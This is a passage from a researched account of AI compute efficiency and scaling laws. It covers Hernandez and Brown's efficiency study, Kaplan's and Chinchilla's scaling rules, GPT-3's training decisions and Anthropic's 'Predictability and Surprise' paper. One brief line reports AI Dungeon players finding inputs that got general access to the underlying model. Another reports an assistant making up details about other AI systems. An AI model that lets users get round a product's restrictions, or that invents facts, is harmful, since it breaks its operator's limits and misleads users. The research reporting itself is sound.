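Many well-known networks never held the record for matching AlexNet with the least compute. VGG-11, from 2014, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet, and ResNet-50 needed a little less than half as much as AlexNet. Their creators wanted higher accuracy. The networks that held the record after 2014 include MobileNet and ShuffleNet, which engineers designed to run on phones with little compute.

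The 44-fold figure depends on some judgment calls, the most important of which concerns the learning rate, or how much each training step changes the parameters. The standard recipe held the rate steady for 30 epochs and then cut it tenfold, and many networks matched AlexNet at epoch 31, just after the cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cuts with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This often raised measured efficiency by a factor of two to four and hardly changed final accuracy. If AlexNet would also have learned faster on a smooth schedule, part of the 44-fold gain comes from the schedule.

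The measured gain also depends on how many epochs are counted for each model. AlexNet trained for 90 epochs but was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown noted that the gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's creators had stopped there. EfficientNet's count of four epochs came from its creators, who had adjusted the run to learn faster at the start. A fifth epoch would have lowered the gain to about 35-fold.

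Other choices made the estimate too low. Hernandez and Brown did little tuning to help the later networks reach AlexNet's performance quickly, and their version of AlexNet started from better initial parameters than the original. Together, these uncertainties could change the gain by perhaps a factor of two in either direction. That is one doubling out of five or six, so the doubling time would still be between about one and two years.

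### Translation and games

Hernandez and Brown applied the same method to a handful of other tasks:

| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Doubling time | Period | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-b1 | 17 months | 4 years | 10-fold |
| Translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 6 months | 3 years | 61-fold |
| Translation | Google's Neural Machine Translation | Transformer | 4 months | 1 year | 9-fold |
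| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 4 months | 1 year | 8-fold |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 25 days | 2 months | 5-fold |

The translation result is the most striking. Seq2Seq, a Google system from 2014, took 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP to train. A small transformer took 3.3 × 10^18 in all and, according to its creators, had matched Seq2Seq's English-to-French score about 20% of the way through:

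$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{19}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 61$$

Part of this gain comes from dropping the ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. The Seq2Seq figure is for an ensemble and is five times OpenAI's 2018 estimate for a single Seq2Seq network. The comparison is fair because Seq2Seq needed the ensemble to reach that score. But ensembles are a compute-intensive way to gain accuracy, and dropping one would save a lot of compute with any network design.

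In Go, AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero with 8 times less compute. Its full training run used 4.4 times less, and it caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 steps. The doubling time of four months means little because it is based on a one-year gap between the two programs, and OpenAI's own 2018 graph dated both to late 2017.

OpenAI Five was the Dota 2 system that beat the world champions in 2019. OpenAI's engineers had trained it for ten months, changing the network as they went, while the game's publisher altered the rules about every two weeks. Rerun was a new system trained on the final version of the game. Some of the fivefold reduction in training compute came from not having to adapt to a changing game, but Hernandez and Brown could not tell how much. They warned that the rates for Go and Dota came from single research groups over short periods and should not be compared directly with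 the rate for a whole field.

### Effective compute

The 2018 analysis had found that the largest training runs used 300,000 times more compute than in 2012. The 2020 analysis found that each unit of compute went further. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to get what they called effective compute:

$$\text{effective compute} = \text{training compute} \times \text{efficiency gain since the base year}$$

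Gains from hardware and algorithms multiply because a more efficient method saves the same proportion of the work on any amount of hardware. If a lab has ten times as much compute as before, and a new method needs half as much for the same result, the lab can do what would have taken twenty times the original compute with the old method. OpenAI compared this to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a fixed amount of compute could do more in 2019 than in 2012.

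The compute trend ended in 2018, so Hernandez and Brown used the efficiency gain up to that year, which was 25-fold:

$$300{,}000 \times 25 = 7{,}500{,}000$$

Matching the largest experiments of 2018 with 2012 methods would have required 7.5 million times the compute of the largest 2012 experiments. Those methods could include a bigger network, more data and some tuning, but nothing more sophisticated.

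In Clearer Thinking's 2023 interview *How quickly is AI advancing?*, Hernandez split the growth in compute further, attributing about 8-fold to Moore's law and about 40,000-fold to higher spending. In doublings, the 7.5 million-fold increase consists of about 15 from spending, 3 from better hardware and between 4 and 5 from better algorithms. By this estimate, algorithms contributed more than hardware, and spending contributed about twice as much as both together.

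Hernandez told Arden Koehler and colleagues that other AI researchers had tended to guess an efficiency gain of about tenfold. Koehler asked whether it wasn't obvious, even without measurement, that the trends in compute and algorithms would multiply. Hernandez answered that a forecaster could have ignored algorithmic improvement if it had been only twofold in five years. At 25-fold, he thought any model of AI progress that included only compute or only algorithms was "kind of doomed".

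The result's implications for the speed of future progress are less clear. Hernandez and Brown thought it was a reason to expect somewhat faster progress in the short term, and possibly a much stronger reason in the long term if the trend continued. But Ben Garfinkel's objection to the 2018 graph applies here too. If the increase was 7.5 million-fold rather than 300,000-fold, each doubling produced even less progress. The better argument for optimism is that algorithmic progress doesn't depend on ever larger training budgets, so it could continue after spending levelled off.

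### Whether the rate applies to the frontier

Multiplying the two trends assumes that the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Hernandez and Brown measured it on training runs hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the largest ones of 2018. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption on language models. They treated the gain as a function *f*(*C*) of compute, so that a new method using *C*/*f*(*C*) matches an old one using *C*. They compared transformers with LSTMs, the older design behind Seq2Seq. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. For most of the smaller improvements they tested, they found that the gain did not vary with scale.

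A single multiplier is therefore a rough approximation at best. If gains in vision and games also grew with scale, the 25-fold estimate was too low for the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues also found that separate improvements overlap. Multiplying the individual gains in their experiments predicted a 21.7-fold combined gain, but they measured a 7.9-fold gain. This is less of a problem for Hernandez and Brown, who measured complete networks, so their results already include the effect of any overlap.

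Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) argued in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that the measured rate also depends heavily on how hard the target is. Early methods can reach an easy target with a moderate amount of extra compute, so later methods do not save much. For a hard target, early methods might need an almost unlimited amount, so nearly all the progress looks algorithmic. They fitted a statistical model to published ImageNet results, using top-1 accuracy, which counts only a network's first guess. They estimated that the compute required halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, near AlexNet's level, and every 0.67 months at 88%.

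Epoch AI's claim that the estimate can vary about tenfold comes from changing the accuracy target, but nearly all of the variation comes from the last step, to 88%. Between 60% and 84% accuracy, the halving time falls only from 7.7 to 5.4 months. The 88% target was slightly above the best result Epoch AI cited for networks trained without extra data, so the model had little data to fit there. Its figure for roughly AlexNet's level of accuracy is also about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, so the choice of target cannot explain the whole disagreement. Epoch AI's overall estimate was nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that this interval includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate.

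Hernandez and Brown had also worried that the choice of target might matter, and were reassured that the doubling time at ResNet-50's level, 17 months, was so close to the 16 months at AlexNet's. But the tenfold gain they reported over four years implies a doubling about every 14 months, not 17. OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020), a public list of results on the code-sharing site GitHub, is also inconsistent. It gives 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a 23-fold difference, but lists the gain as 10. A 23-fold gain would mean a doubling every 11 months. At least one of these entries must be wrong, so the agreement between the two targets is weak evidence that the target does not matter.

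Measuring against a fixed target also leaves out the progress that first made the target reachable. AlexNet was a large advance over earlier image-recognition systems, but the measurement uses it as the baseline and so doesn't count that advance. Hernandez and Brown suggested that scaling up DQN, DeepMind's early Atari program, until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo might easily have taken 1,000 or more times as much compute as AlphaGo. They considered such breakthroughs a larger part of progress than the later savings, and Hernandez called the 25-fold gain a floor. That is reasonable, but nobody had measured how much compute the older methods would have needed, and some might never have reached the new level.

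The choice of tasks could bias the estimate upward. Every task on the list had attracted heavy investment, and researchers agreed that progress on each had been large. Hernandez and Brown said they might have found only small gains on certain reasoning tasks. They also counted only the final training run. EfficientNet's figure of 0.069 teraflop/s-days is the compute needed to train the model once the design is known, and it excludes the automated search that found the design, which used more compute.

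Despite these problems, the 44-fold gain holds up well as a record of how much less compute an existing ability came to require. As an estimate of algorithmic progress at the frontier, the 16-month doubling time is one data point from an old task and is probably too slow. In 2023 Hernandez himself called it an underestimate of progress, and later work on language models has generally found faster rates, such as the sixfold yearly reduction in required compute reported in Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*.

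### The public tracker

OpenAI promised in the blog post to keep tracking efficiency records in public, starting with image recognition and translation. It argued that following these records would give policymakers a better sense of what AI abilities cost and how quickly that cost was falling. The decline matters for any rule that counts raw compute, since the same amount of compute produces more ability each year. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and two universities had called the year before for papers to report efficiency alongside accuracy, as VentureBeat noted in its report on the launch.

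The tracker, the GitHub list with the inconsistent ResNet-50 entry, covered two levels of performance in image recognition and two in translation. Anyone could propose a new record by editing the tables and adding the supporting calculations. OpenAI expected submissions and wrote that there were probably records it did not know about. Adding one could only have raised the measured gain, because the method keeps the lowest compute at each date.

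OpenAI created the repository on 13 April 2020 and last changed it on 1 June, 24 days after the paper came out. A copy of GitHub's record from January 2025 still shows 1 June as the date of the last change. The repository's list has 12 entries, all from OpenAI's original analysis, and none is for a system newer than EfficientNet. The folder for outside calculations contains only a placeholder file.

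The work stopped about seven months before the departures that led to Anthropic, so they do not explain why it ended. They would have made it harder to restart, since suggestions for new benchmarks were to go to Hernandez's own email address. The tracker also offered contributors little beyond credit. Hernandez had told Koehler that nobody was yet trying to minimise the compute needed to reach AlexNet's level, and that this made the number more trustworthy. For the same reason, few people would have had a record to submit.

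Later projects show that a public efficiency contest can attract many contributors. In the NanoGPT speedrun, participants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight GPUs. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. These contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. OpenAI later ran a contest in which participants sought the lowest loss with a fixed training time and model size. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions in eight weeks.

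METR attributed 6.7-fold of the speedrun's 31-fold speedup to techniques that participants had taken directly from existing papers or software, 3.0-fold to adaptations of earlier work, and only 1.6-fold to ideas invented for the speedrun. Much of the early progress in the competition therefore came from catching up with what researchers elsewhere already knew. Because the speedrun measures time, its results also include gains from faster software, which Hernandez and Brown deliberately excluded by counting operations.

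Hernandez and Brown wrote that if efficiency began to improve only about twofold every five years, this would be a widely understandable sign that algorithmic progress had slowed. Detecting that change would require a long-running record, which a single study could not provide. OpenAI's tracker could not provide one either, because it stopped before anyone had added a new result.

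## Scaling laws as a planning tool

The efficiency studies compared existing methods, but a lab about to spend millions of dollars on a training run needs to predict its result, and it usually can't afford to do the run twice. A scaling law is a formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or training compute. Researchers can fit one to cheap runs and use it to predict the loss of an expensive one. OpenAI's scaling laws of January 2020 helped justify GPT-3, but they turned out to be wrong about how to divide a budget between model size and data.

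### Baidu's learning curves

Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu had found similar regularities two years earlier. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, used about 50 years of GPU time on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. They cut each training set into pieces that roughly doubled in size, searched for the best model for each piece, and scored all the models on the same held-out examples. Once a piece was large enough for a model to do better than guessing, the error followed a power law:

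$$\text{error} = \alpha \, m^{\beta}$$

Here *m* is the number of training examples, and β is a negative exponent that sets how quickly the error falls. Most earlier theory predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1. At −0.5, four times the data halves the error. Hestness and colleagues measured about −0.30 for speech and −0.066 for models that predict the next word. At −0.066, halving the error takes nearly 40,000 times the data.

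Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. Hestness and colleagues therefore suggested comparing designs on small datasets and scaling up the best one. They also suggested using the curves to work out how much computing power a target accuracy would require, and treating any departure from the curve as a sign of a training problem. When their own language models departed from the curve on larger datasets, they adjusted the batch size and learning rate, which usually closed much of the gap.

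### Three power laws for language

Kaplan and colleagues extended this approach to model size and compute. They trained transformers with as few as 768 and as many as 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They left embeddings, the tables of numbers that represent the tokens in a model's vocabulary, out of their parameter counts because the results then followed clearer trends.

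They fitted three laws, with *N* for parameters, *D* for tokens and *C* for compute in petaflop/s-days:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4 \times 10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1 \times 10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Each law holds when the other ingredients are plentiful enough not to limit the result, and the compute law also assumes that the model is the best size for the budget. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

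Taking logarithms of the compute law gives

$$\log L = 0.050 \log(3.1 \times 10^8) - 0.050 \log C$$

This is a straight line with a slope of −0.050 when both axes are logarithmic. A straight line on such a plot means that multiplying compute by the same factor always cuts the loss by the same percentage. For a tenfold increase,

$$10^{-0.050} \approx 0.89$$

so the loss falls by about 11%. The formula gives a loss of 2.66 for 1 petaflop/s-day, 2.37 for 10 and 2.11 for 100. The first of these steps raises the typical probability that the model gives the right token from 7.0% to 9.4%. Each further cut of 11% costs ten times as much as the one before, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

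The law for compute held over eight orders of magnitude and the law for model size over six, but the law for dataset size held over only a little more than two. Kaplan and colleagues found that varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss by only a few percent, so a planner could concentrate on the size of the budget. They had no theory to explain the laws, and warned that without one it was hard to know when the laws could be trusted.

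### Images, video, mathematics and code

A power law with nothing added to it predicts that loss will eventually fall to zero. That can't be right for language, since nobody can predict every next word. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, added a floor:

$$L(x) = L_\infty + \left(\frac{x_0}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The floor *L*<sub>∞</sub> is an estimate of the randomness in the data, which no model can remove. A better model can reduce the second term. This formula fitted transformers trained on images, video, pairs of images and captions, and mathematics problems. The compute exponents were 0.19 for images of 8 by 8 pixels, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics.

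Near the floor, a small drop in total loss can be a large improvement. Under the fitted law for 8-by-8 images, increasing compute from 1 to 10 petaflop/s-days lowers the total loss by only 0.4% but the reducible part by 35%. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their models for 32-by-32 images to classify photographs, the classification error kept falling smoothly with model size even where the original loss had nearly levelled off. A planner who watched only the total loss might have stopped scaling up too soon.

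Developers often train a model on plentiful general data and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller specialised dataset. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured how much the general training was worth when the specialised data was code in the programming language Python. They compared models that had first trained on ordinary text with models of the same size that had seen only Python. The "effective data transferred", *D*<sub>T</sub>, is the extra Python that the second kind of model would have needed to reach the same loss:

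$$D_T = 1.9 \times 10^4 \times D_F^{0.18} \times N^{0.38}$$

*D*<sub>F</sub> is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, the formula gives about 140 million characters, nearly 500 times the fine-tuning data. The paper's graph shows about 1,000 times for this case, so the formula can be off by a factor of two.

A developer can use the exponents to compare the benefits of more data and a larger model. A tenfold larger model multiplies the transferred data by 2.4, and a hundredfold larger fine-tuning set multiplies it by 2.3. If the specialised data is expensive, as human ratings of summaries are, a larger model may be cheaper than more data. Hernandez and colleagues suggested checking this by fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of the existing data, then trying several model sizes on the full set.

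The formula works only when Python training data is scarce. When there was plenty, pretraining on text made small models worse, an effect Hernandez and colleagues called ossification. They tested only transfer to Python. Their formula also has no term for the amount of pretraining, so developers can't use it to decide how much pretraining to do. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses a formula that includes the amounts of both pretraining and fine-tuning data.

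### From small runs to a training budget

Kaplan and colleagues' most practical result was a rule for dividing a compute budget. Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, so training, which costs three forward passes, takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

With a fixed amount of compute, *C*, a developer can train a large model on a little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as *C*<sup>0.73</sup> and the best amount of text as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>. By their estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times as large and use 1.9 times as much text.

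Kaplan and colleagues also advised stopping training early. Researchers typically trained a model until its loss was within about 2% of the lowest it could reach. They calculated that a model 2.7 times as large, stopped about 10% above its own lowest loss, would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

A developer can use scaling laws by training a series of small models, fitting a line to their losses, and extending it to the planned budget to estimate the loss and the best model size. An appendix to the paper by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic describes further uses. If a larger model does no better than a smaller one, the developer should look for a bug, such as a rounding error or bad data. If a new design improves a model no more than making it 10% bigger would, the developer can choose whichever is cheaper. The laws also help a developer compare its own models with a rival's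 of a different size.

Ganguli and colleagues used film recommendations to test a cost forecast. Their larger language models predicted users' ratings more accurately, but even the largest had an average error of 0.94, compared with 0.82 for the best specialised system. Extending the trend, they estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match that system, about 1,500 times as many as Megatron-Turing NLG, one of the largest models of the time. The forecast was a good reason not to build a language model for this purpose, and it shows how a company can use a scaling law to avoid paying for a large experiment.

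"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" argued that scaling laws "de-risk" investment in large models, because a company can spend a known amount for a fairly predictable return. The spending and the model's loss are predictable, but the return is predictable only if the abilities customers pay for improve smoothly as the loss falls, and some abilities do not.

### The decision to train GPT-3

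GPT-3 is the clearest case of a company acting on these laws. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) cited the smooth fall in loss as a reason to expect that a much larger model would also be better at learning a task from a few examples in its input. Henighan and colleagues wrote that scaling laws had "partially motivated" the work.

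Some researchers had argued against further scaling because doubling the size of the best model had improved its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by only 1.5%. GPT-3 then scored 76% with no examples in its prompt, 8 points above the previous record.

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, to check the trend as well as use it. The compute law held for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. They also followed the advice to favor model size over data. Their model with about 3 billion parameters took roughly the same compute to train as RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model almost ten times smaller that had trained on far more text.

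The scaling laws supported OpenAI's decision to build a very large model, but they did not determine GPT-3's exact size or amount of training data. For GPT-3's compute budget of about 3,600 petaflop/s-days, Kaplan and colleagues' rule gives a model of about 500 billion parameters trained on about 100 billion tokens. GPT-3 had about a third as many parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the same number as all seven smaller models.

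### Company plans and public forecasts

Even with the same scaling law, a government that wants to anticipate AI progress has a much harder problem than a company planning its next model. The company knows its own methods, data and budget, and needs to predict only its next model's loss. If the prediction is wrong, it wastes its own money.

A scaling law relates loss to compute rather than to dates, so a public forecaster also has to predict spending. If compute grows tenfold a year, as it did on OpenAI's 2018 trend, the law implies that loss falls 11% a year. At fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the growth since 2020, loss falls about 8%. Better algorithms would speed up the decline. Losses also depend on the text and on how a company divides it into tokens, so an outsider can't plot several companies' figures on one trend line. And a government needs to know what a model will be able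 to do, which can't be determined from loss alone.

The public therefore had more general information than a lab could work out for itself. Brundage and Clark helped to write *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a workshop on GPT-3. It records that several participants expected the gains to continue in much larger models. Policymakers could learn from this the direction of progress, but not what a given budget would achieve or when anyone would spend it.

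### The correction by DeepMind

Other companies copied GPT-3's proportions. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters and was trained on 270 billion tokens. In March 2022, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al.) showed that such models were much too large for their data.

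The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and estimated the best proportions of model size and training text in three ways. In the easiest to follow, they trained models of many sizes with the same amount of compute, giving the smaller ones more text. The final losses, plotted against model size, formed a U-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Smaller models couldn't make full use of the text, and larger ones were trained on too little text. The team did this for nine compute budgets and fitted a line through the nine best sizes.

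For another estimate, they trained each size of model for four different lengths of time and picked out the lowest loss at every level of compute. They also fitted a formula to all the final losses:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the lowest possible loss, the middle term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the last is the loss added by having too little text. Minimising the total for a fixed value of 6*ND* gives the best ratio of parameters to text.

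| | Model size grows as | Text grows as | Tenfold compute: model | Tenfold compute: text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | *C*<sup>0.73</sup> | *C*<sup>0.27</sup> | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |
| Hoffmann, lowest loss at each compute level | *C*<sup>0.50</sup> | *C*<sup>0.50</sup> | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| Hoffmann, fixed budgets | *C*<sup>0.49</sup> | *C*<sup>0.51</sup> | 3.1 times | 3.2 times |
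| Hoffmann, fitted formula | *C*<sup>0.46</sup> | *C*<sup>0.54</sup> | 2.9 times | 3.5 times |

All three estimates imply that model size and the amount of training text should grow at about the same rate. The fitted formula is the weakest of the three. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an implausibly narrow range for its model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt using partly reconstructed data, criticises their confidence intervals. The other two estimates don't rely on this formula, so the main conclusion still holds.

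The practical difference is large. For the compute that OpenAI spent on GPT-3, the options look like this:

| | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | about 500 billion | about 100 billion | 0.2 |
| GPT-3 as trained | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Hoffmann's rule | about 50 billion | about 1 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter of Gopher's, and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, more than four times as many. It scored 67.6% on the MMLU benchmark, against 60.0% for Gopher, and did worse on only 4 of the benchmark's 57 subjects. On BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks, it averaged 65.1%, against 54.4% for Gopher. It also beat Megatron-Turing NLG on most of the tests they shared, despite being less than a seventh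 the size.

This is strong evidence, though it comes from only one pair of large models. The two also differed in other ways, such as the algorithm that adjusted their parameters and the mix of sources in their training text. Some test passages may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set, so Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on measures of plain text prediction, where such overlap would matter most.

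The result also surprised public forecasters. In 2021, 73 of them had predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score would be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the 2023 figure 15 months early, using no more compute than Gopher.

The better balance between model size and training data made data the bottleneck. By the DeepMind team's main estimate, a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, some 70 times what GPT-3 used, and would need about 220 times Gopher's compute. A company that followed Hoffmann's rule therefore had to plan for collecting much more good text, in addition to the chips and larger models that Kaplan's rule emphasized.

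### Why the two studies disagreed

The two rules do not disagree everywhere. Gundlach and colleagues restate Kaplan's rule, with compute in FLOP, as

$$N = 3.6 \times 10^{-6} \, C^{0.73}$$

Kaplan's rule and Hoffmann's estimates both give an optimal model size of roughly 300 million parameters at about 10^19 FLOP, or a tenth of a petaflop/s-day. GPT-3 used about 31,000 times as much compute. Over that range, the difference between Kaplan's exponent of 0.73 and Hoffmann's 0.50 grows into a tenfold difference in model size. Kaplan's rule was reasonable for small models, and the error came from extrapolating a slightly too steep line a long way.

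Hoffmann and colleagues attributed their disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. A model's loss improves as the rate falls. In a run planned for 130 billion tokens, the rate is still high after 20 billion, so the loss at that point is worse than at the end of a run planned for 20 billion. They argued that Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for all their models and so underestimated how well short runs perform. Short runs matter most at small budgets. If they look worse than they are, a smaller model trained for longer seems to be the best choice at a small budget, and the estimated best model size rises too steeply as the budget grows.

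Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result on two datasets and correcting possible causes of the discrepancy. They found three causes: the compute used by the model's last layer, the length of the warmup, and optimizer settings that needed to change with model size. After they corrected these, their results closely matched Hoffmann's rule. Carefully lowering the learning rate was not essential. Their explanation is more convincing than Hoffmann's because they reproduced the error and then removed it.

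The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the computation this takes, or the embeddings. This hardly matters for GPT-3, where a table for 50,257 tokens holds about 0.4% of the parameters. But one of Kaplan's small models had about 0.4 million parameters by their count and another 6.4 million in its embedding table. As models get bigger, the parameters that Kaplan and colleagues counted make up more of the total, so their count grows faster than the model does. Counting this way made the lines cleaner, but it also helped make one of them too steep. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) also identifies it as a source of the disagreement.

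The warmup is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues generally used a warmup of 3,000 steps of about 524,000 tokens each, or about 1.6 billion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 50 million parameters should finish training after 1 billion tokens, before this warmup would have ended. Many of their models were about that size or smaller, so the long warmup made their short runs look worse than necessary.

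Kaplan and colleagues had listed some of these weaknesses. They wrote that they might have failed to tune an important setting, and that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs. They also noticed that their laws contradicted each other. If the amount of training text grows only as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>, where *C* is compute, the data law allows the loss to fall by about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute, while the compute law predicts 11%. Beyond about 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allows. They suggested that this point might be where models had learned everything they reliably could from text.

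A simpler explanation is that the rule provided too little text. If text grows as *C*<sup>0.50</sup>, the data law allows loss to fall by just over 10% for each tenfold increase in compute, and the contradiction almost disappears. Henighan and colleagues had found the same problem with images and had suggested that the best proportions might eventually change. But they also found that the best model size grew roughly as *C*<sup>0.7</sup> for every kind of data. This was weaker support for Kaplan's rule than it seemed, because much the same team had used similar methods in both studies.

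If anything, the mistake made OpenAI's forecasts too pessimistic. The compute law predicted the loss of models with a poor balance of model size and training data, and a developer who corrected the balance could reach a lower loss for the same money.

Hoffmann's rule minimizes only the compute needed to train a model to a given loss. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a third of what training takes. Running it has therefore used as much compute as training it once users have put through three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Chinchilla would reach that point after 4.2 trillion tokens. A company that expects heavy use can save money by training a smaller model on more tokens than the rule recommends.

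## Predictable loss and sudden abilities

Anthropic's *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, released in February 2022, argued that a large model's total loss can be predicted, but not its specific abilities, the inputs people will give it, or the outputs it will produce. Clark, Amodei and Deep Ganguli wrote the paper, and Ganguli ran the experiments.

### How a smooth average can hide a jump

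Loss can fall predictably even when an ability appears suddenly, because loss is an average over a huge range of text and any one task makes up a tiny part of it. Suppose that one token in a million is a digit in the answer to an addition problem. A model that guesses among the ten digits has a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, on each of those tokens. If a larger model gets nearly all of them right, its average loss falls by only about 0.0000023, too little to notice on a loss curve. Ganguli and colleagues called this combination of predictable loss and sudden abilities paradoxical, and compared it to the weather, since seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day.

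This explains how an ability could jump without disturbing the scaling law. To show that some abilities do jump, they took three examples from earlier work:

| Task | Models | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition | GPT-3 | under 1% correct below 6 billion parameters | 8% at 13 billion, 80% at 175 billion |
| MMLU | Gopher | under 30% below 6 billion parameters (guessing earns 25%) | 60% at 280 billion |
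| Writing short programs | Google's program synthesis models | 6% of programs work at 68 billion parameters | 13% at 138 billion |

The addition result is the most striking. The Gopher figures compare two model sizes more than 40-fold apart, so they fit a steady climb as well as a jump. Google's models improved very little as they grew a hundredfold and then doubled their score when their size next doubled, but that score was still only 13%.

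### Abilities nobody had looked for

An ability can also surprise a developer because nobody has tested for it. AI Dungeon, a text adventure game, ran on a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that made it discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

For their main experiment, Ganguli and colleagues chose recidivism prediction, or guessing whether a defendant will commit another crime. They picked this task because its potential harm was obvious, and did not think anyone should use language models for it. Their data covered more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and included risk scores from COMPAS, a proprietary program that the news organisation ProPublica had found inaccurate and racially biased.

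Ganguli and colleagues gave the model a defendant's sex, age, charge and criminal record, and asked whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The prompt's wording came from an earlier experiment on people with little or no experience of criminal justice. The researchers put 50 labelled examples, less than 1% of the data, before each question, and compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". A second version of the prompt also stated the defendant's race.

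Larger models did better, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. They also became more biased. A false positive here is someone the model expects to reoffend who does not. For COMPAS, the false positive rate was 1.92 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 without race in the prompt and 2.21 with it. But the language model had fewer false positives overall. When the prompt stated race, its rates were 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS. (The language model's two rates imply a ratio nearer 2.4 than 2.21.)

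Measures of fairness conflict, so no algorithm can satisfy all of them. Another measure, the ratio of accuracy for Black and white defendants, showed no clear trend with model size. Crime datasets like this one also contain measurement errors and biases, so the results are weak evidence of what would happen in a real court.

The recidivism experiment is better evidence of an unnoticed ability than of a sudden one. Accuracy rose gradually with model size, and so did the false positive ratio once models reached about 12 billion parameters, although Ganguli and colleagues mentioned "abrupt emergence" when they introduced the experiment. Anyone who had run the test on several smaller models could have seen the trend. Anthropic had not trained its models to predict recidivism, so it had no particular reason to run the test.

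A model's outputs can be predictable on average even when individual outputs are surprising. Ganguli and colleagues drew 25 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from models of several sizes and scored them with an automatic toxicity detector, a type of tool that can be biased against some minority groups. Average toxicity rose smoothly with model size. But when they asked Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter assistant to say something offensive, it instead listed offences by other AI systems, with some details made up.

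### Why predictability encourages investment

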